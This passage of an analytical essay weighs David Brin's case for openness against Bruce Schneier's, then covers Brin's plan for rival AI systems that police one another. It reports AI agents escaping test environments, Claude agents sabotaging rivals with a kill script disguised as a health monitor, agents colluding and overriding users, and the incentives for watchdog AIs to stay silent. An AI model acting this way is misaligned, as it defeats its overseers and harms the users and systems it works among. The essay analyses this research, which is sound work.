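Brin's usual reply is that secrets leak. He told Communications of the ACM that a lock has to fail only once before anyone can copy the information without limit. That is a good reason not to rely on secrecy forever, but delaying a leak can still be valuable if defenders use the time. He also argues that the enemies of open societies suffer when their plans and methods are exposed, whereas open societies are at worst inconvenienced. This is plausible when the secret is a terrorist group's membership or a shell company's ownership,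 but much less plausible when it is a set of instructions that a terrorist group could follow.

Brin's position is stronger if openness applies mainly to people and institutions. The public could know who runs a laboratory, who pays for it and what accidents it has had, without seeing the recipe for a pathogen. His hope for the next half-century, "worldwide transparency of ownership and power and action", is largely for this kind of openness. He also says that a small secret is easier to guard than a large one. Restricting the recipe would still mean that fewer critics could check the technical work, as in the case of the five who had access. Reviewers from rival institutions could restore some of that scrutiny if they were free to report what they found.

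Some harms may also be too fast or too final for anyone to correct. Vinge's hard takeoff, for example, would leave almost no time for public argument. Markets and science improve when people learn from mistakes, which requires that people survive them. Brin himself said in 2013 that humanity could not risk many mistakes. If a flaw could end civilisation, even the 12 per cent chance that 20 independent critics would miss it is far too high, and resiliency could not compensate for that risk.

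For such cases Brin has to rely on anticipation, with critics examining plans before anyone carries them out. This is possible when a project is large and public, but much harder when one person can act alone, as in the future his essay begins with. Openness can improve the odds that critics will hear of a plan in time, but it can't guarantee it.

### Schneier and unequal power

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that mutual disclosure fails when the parties start with unequal power. A police officer who sees someone's identification can use it to search databases, open a police record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives the citizen no comparable power. Similarly, it makes no sense for a patient who is asked to undress to tell the doctor to undress first.

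Schneier describes existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to its recipient. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose information is worth *xᵖ*, where *x* is the amount and *p* is the holder's power, and that a citizen has a power of 1 and the state a power of 3. If each has two units of information about the other, they are worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the state. If each side then discloses two more units, the values become 4 and 64. The state's advantage grows from fourfold to sixteenfold, even though both sides disclosed the same amount.

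Schneier concludes that forcing governments to be open is generally good, because it narrows the power gap between them and ordinary people, and that forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad, because it widens that gap. He wants cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but he opposes mass surveillance programmes that operate without a warrant or probable cause.

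Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), accepts that unequal power is the problem but says that the Enlightenment has been working on it for two centuries. One method is to set elites against each other, for example regulators against business magnates or unions against management. Another is for citizens to form organisations that pool their influence and raise their common "Schneier exponent". In the invented example, an organisation that raised the citizens' exponent from 1 to 2 would make their four units worth 16, which would only return the state's advantage to its original fourfold. If rivalry among officials also reduced the state's exponent from 3 to 2, the advantage would disappear. Brin's answer can therefore succeed, but it depends on organisation and divided power as much as on mutual visibility.

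Brin also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny. He expects elites to control the definition of "powerful" and exploit every exception. Open-government laws already draw part of this line, since they apply to public bodies and not to private citizens. But his question is a good one for companies and rich individuals, who can have great power without holding office.

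Brin compares society to a restaurant to argue that openness can protect privacy. Diners who lean over to eavesdrop get caught because others can see them, whereas paper screens between the tables would let them listen unnoticed. The comparison works for people in the same room with roughly equal power, but someone whose records are being searched from another city has no way to look back. Boing Boing (2008), a blog that discussed Schneier's column, also doubted that anyone can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything. It cited a secret, high-security online tax system for the very rich in Britain, which had come to light the previous December. Brin could reply that this secret did come out, but there is no way to know how many others remain hidden.

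Schneier and Brin agree about more than their titles suggest. Schneier describes how Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, and the defence produced the recording. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury. Brin takes such cases as evidence for his own view. He also claims that judges throw out the arrest every time police detain somebody for recording them, which is surely too strong. The recording helped Crespo only because he had a lawyer and a court that could act on it, so the case supports accountability more than visibility alone.

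The remaining disagreement is about ordinary people. Schneier wants to protect their privacy, while Brin expects them to be visible whatever the law says. Brin compares the coming world to a village where everybody knows everybody's business, which might be tolerant or might let "the mighty and the narrow-minded" suppress anyone unusual. An intolerant village would damage his own remedy, because people who fear their neighbours' disapproval tend to say what their neighbours say, and 20 critics who all say the same thing are worth little more than one. Some privacy for ordinary people may therefore be necessary to keep critics independent.

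## From the essay to rival AI systems, 2009 to 2026

In March 2009 Brin wrote for a week as a guest on futurist George Dvorsky's blog. *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity* (Brin, 2009) reprints Dvorsky's introduction, which restates the four paths and quotes an email from Brin. Brin wrote that his singularity friends "think I am an awful grouch", while his conservative friends took him for "a godmaker freak". He thought superhuman machines were possible but saw no reason to assume they would be kind. In 2006 his remedy had been open criticism among people, and over the following years he argued that machines could criticise one another in the same way.

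### Secret projects and moratoriums

About five years later Dvorsky interviewed Brin for Gizmodo, a technology website. Dvorsky had written about a self-improving AI that destroys civilisation, and Brin objected that the story assumed secret development. He compared the story to Michael Crichton's novels, such as *Jurassic Park*, in which every calamity follows from a project rushed in secret. He argued that if developers worked under open criticism, others might find the flaws in time. Dvorsky replied that he assumed the worst on purpose, so that people would act to prevent it. That made his article a self-preventing prophecy of the kind Brin admired, and Brin accepted it as an important thought experiment.

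Events in 2026 support only part of Brin's objection. *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (Brin, 2026) quotes a news report on AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that escaped their test environments and broke into real systems. Both companies disclosed what had happened, so outsiders could learn from it, but only after the break-ins.

In the Gizmodo interview, Brin also held up the Asilomar moratorium on genetic engineering as a model, because biologists had gained both safety and rapid progress. By 2026 he no longer thought anyone could repeat it for AI. In the book excerpt that Metro Silicon Valley published, he argues that companies expecting trillions in profit will never all agree to stop, and that secret laboratories and Wall Street trading firms would ignore a pause. He adds that a forced pause would drive talented researchers to those laboratories. His example is Qian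 Xuesen, a rocket scientist who was driven out of the United States by anti-communist suspicion in the 1950s and then advanced China's missile programme.

Qian left because officials persecuted him, which is different from a pause that applies to everyone. Brin also exaggerates when he says that none of the conditions of 1975 exist today. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) estimates that there are about three dozen corporate AI "castles". Their representatives would fit in one room, and the companies are few enough and well enough known to negotiate. The harder problem is that each company expects to lose a fortune if it stops and a rival does not.

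### More AI systems, not fewer

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, an essay Brin wrote in about 2016, describes six routes to AI. Engineers might program it by hand, train it, copy it from the human brain or build it by enhancing living minds. It might also emerge by accident when they combine simpler systems. Brin prefers the sixth route, in which families raise robots as children, because people have long experience of raising children who become stronger and cleverer than their parents. Developers trained the leading systems of 2026 on huge amounts of data instead of raising them in families.

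He then rejects the usual remedies. He thinks people would give up the research or regulate it tightly only after some awful trauma. Built-in rules would fail because clever machines would "become lawyers" and reinterpret them, as Asimov's robots do. Preaching ethics to the machines would do no better. In his view, thousands of years of preaching hardly restrained the worst human beings, but giving their victims and rivals the power to fight back did restrain them.

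Brin therefore wants more AI systems, provided they are independent of one another, roughly equal in power and rewarded for holding one another accountable. He admits that this would be difficult to set up, but he thinks people could tip the balance among the machines by forming alliances with some of them.

That role depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose that two rival systems have strengths of 100 and 98, and that humanity can add 3 to either side. People can then decide which system prevails. If the strengths are 100 and 50, human support can't change the outcome, and the stronger system has no reason to seek it. An intelligence explosion of the kind Vinge described could quickly produce such a gap, because the first system to improve itself would gain strength faster than the others.

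As a last resort, Brin argues to the machines themselves that only a fairly open and competitive society ever created AI, so they should organise themselves the same way if they want to create something greater. But a machine that mainly wants to stay in power could conclude that it should prevent competition, since competition would produce its replacement. Brin partly concedes this when he suggests that a truly intelligent machine might refuse to design its successor.

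### Identity, exposure and reward

Brin's later writings explain how the rivalry would work. In blog posts from 2023 and 2024, gathered on the page *Contemplating life* (Brin, 2024), he complains that experts imagine AI in only three forms: it obeys a few companies or governments, it spreads everywhere in countless copies, or it merges into one all-powerful machine. He proposes a fourth form, a society of separate individuals in which "distinctly different AIs" would compete and report one another's flaws and misdeeds.

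Nobody can punish an AI system that has no identity. If a program can copy itself, misbehave and vanish, its victims have no one to accuse. A lasting identity also lets a system build a reputation that it can lose. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) reports that Brin wants a unique digital licence for every AI system that acts on its own, and "white hat" systems to fight the bad ones on people's behalf.

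Duncan Cairncross, a reader of Brin's blog, commented on Brin's updates to *AIlien Minds* (2026) that a person has one body, but an AI system may not have hardware of its own. It is then unclear what the individual is. Brin had suggested an answer in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 article for *Wired*. Each system would keep a core of its memory in a particular piece of hardware, even if it did most of its work elsewhere, and others could refuse to deal with any system that lacked such a core. This would show which machine was behind an action, but not whether that machine still ran the same software, so an owner could retrain a system and keep its reputation.

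*Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026) contains a summary of the book by Anthropic's model Claude, which Brin calls accurate. The summary adds disputation arenas, where AI systems would test one another's claims in formal contests modelled on courts and scientific review. In an invented example, one company's AI system manages a hospital's purchases and secretly favours a supplier. A rival's system notices the pattern and submits the records to an arena, which confirms the charge. The first system then loses contracts to the second.

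Brin describes the reward in biological terms. Systems that behave well and expose those that don't should get to reproduce, and over time such systems would become common. He believes that these rewards will shape AI for longer than any design, and that they could keep working after companies and governments have lost control. He distrusts confinement for the same reason. When a provider offered to run Google's Gemini model on a server with no outside connection, Brin objected that isolation favours whichever systems escape, and that these would become the ancestors of all the rest. His objection holds only if escaped systems can copy themselves and confined ones cannot adapt. The larger gap in his plan is who would hand out the rewards once people have lost control. If machines did, they would already have to be honest for the rewards to work.

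Brin (2026) summarizes his whole case in a January essay for a study on human resilience, where he calls reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators". Competition has certainly helped, but law, religion, schooling and family life also restrain people, and Brin does not separate their effects in his historical account. According to his web page for *AiLIEN MINDS*, one chapter of the book is titled "Destinies & Singularities ... and Nightmares", which links it to the 2006 essay.

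### Shared blind spots

Brin's plan needs critics that fail in different ways, and AI systems are more likely than people to share a blind spot. Two copies of a model have had the same training, and even models from rival companies learn from many of the same books and websites. Brin mentions that language models have passed traits to models they helped to train, through hidden signals in the data. If a company trained a watchdog on the output of the model it was meant to check, the watchdog might pick up that model's faults.

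Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of Claude agents. An article by 一水 (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, describes one in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their leads in a forum. They found 266 flaws. Agents that worked in parallel without communicating found 21. The two groups differed in computing use and in how widely they searched, so the totals do not measure efficiency. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the forum group had missed. Some of those nine may reflect the different search, but they are a reason to have some critics work separately.

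Agents can also lose their independence when they talk to each other. According to 一水, the agents tended to follow the majority and ignore a minority that held the decisive evidence. A single honest critic might then find a fault but fail to persuade the others, which is what an arena is supposed to prevent.

### Collusion and sabotage

Rival AI systems may gain more by protecting one another than by reporting one another. Brin expects intelligent machines to see the value of fair competition once they work through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly, but two AI systems that watch each other could cooperate by staying silent about what the other does.

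Suppose reporting a rival earns a single reward of 10, while keeping quiet earns 2 a month for as long as the secret lasts. If the secret has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month, it lasts ten months on average and silence is worth 20, so the systems collude. If other watchers cut the chance to 70 per cent, the secret lasts a little over three months on average and silence is worth less than 7, so reporting is the better choice. Lasting identities let systems earn reputations, but they also let two partners recognise each other and keep their bargain. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

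Anthropic found collusion among its agents, and Brin acknowledges that danger. He writes that agents can join forces when they share an external target, or else treat one another as prey.

Anthropic's researchers also saw the second kind of behaviour. They gave three Claude agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling them about one another. According to 一水, each agent was to rewrite the code in a different programming language. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, fighting over the project rather than exposing any wrongdoing. Mythos, the most capable model, prepared to remove its rivals' access. Opus 4.8 wrote a script that kept finding and stopping its rivals' programs, and disguised it as a system health monitor.

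The researchers noted that the agents lacked human norms, reputations and means of redress, and Brin would add "incentives" and "accountability" to that list. His reading is fair, because nobody rewarded the agents for reporting misconduct and they had no arena in which to settle their dispute. The experiment shows how rivalry can go wrong without his mechanism, but it does not test the mechanism.

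Copies from one company are also only a partial test because they share their training. They may miss the same faults, and they may understand one another so well that they could collude more easily than real competitors would. A fairer trial would use systems from several companies, give them lasting identities and reward them for accusations that turned out to be true. It would also have to run long enough for the rewards to influence which systems survived.

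### Judging the accusations

Even if the critics are independent and honest enough to speak up, people still have to decide which accusations to believe. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Every group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. If agents make such claims when the stakes are as low as a food order, rewarding accusations could produce many false ones. An arena would have to penalise false accusations without deterring honest critics.

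In that study, simple rules improved how agents behaved together, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to design such an arena. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Blocking orders until agents had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A leader, however, brings back some of the central power that Brin wants to avoid.

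Brin expects people to fall for clever tricks and relies on rival AI systems to warn them. But someone who can't recognize a trick may be no better at judging a warning about it. The best solution is to demand evidence that is easier to check than to produce. For example, an engineer can read a script disguised as a health monitor and see that it stops other programs. In a more extreme case from mathematics, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Nobody needs to read all those lines, because a much smaller program can verify them.

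An accusation can come close to that standard if it concerns a missing payment or an altered file, but not if it concerns motives. The most important accusation may be that a rival is behaving well only until it has more power, and there may be no record that proves it.

### The twenty-year horizon

In *DAVID BRIN looks at science and technology*, Brin says the changes described in his 2006 essay could occur within "twenty or so years", about one human generation. That period ends around now. Because he wrote "could", he is not refuted if the changes have not occurred, but his essay can now be compared with what has happened.

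AI has come close to the future he asked readers to take seriously. The evidence includes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the view of Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though they might not. Machines have thus surpassed people at some very difficult work, but they have not yet caused the complete break with earlier experience that Vinge meant by a singularity. The period in which Vinge expected it has four years left.

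The small biochemical laboratory has developed more slowly. Research laboratories can buy benchtop machines that print DNA, so part of the equipment has shrunk as Brin suggested. In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also studies biological risks, reported that these machines could make strands of about 200 letters and expected much longer ones within a few years. Even a small virus has a genome of several thousand letters. These specialist machines have not spread into private homes as computers did. Their users also need training, which AI systems may increasingly be able to provide, so the danger from a small laboratory now depends partly on how well those systems refuse harmful requests.
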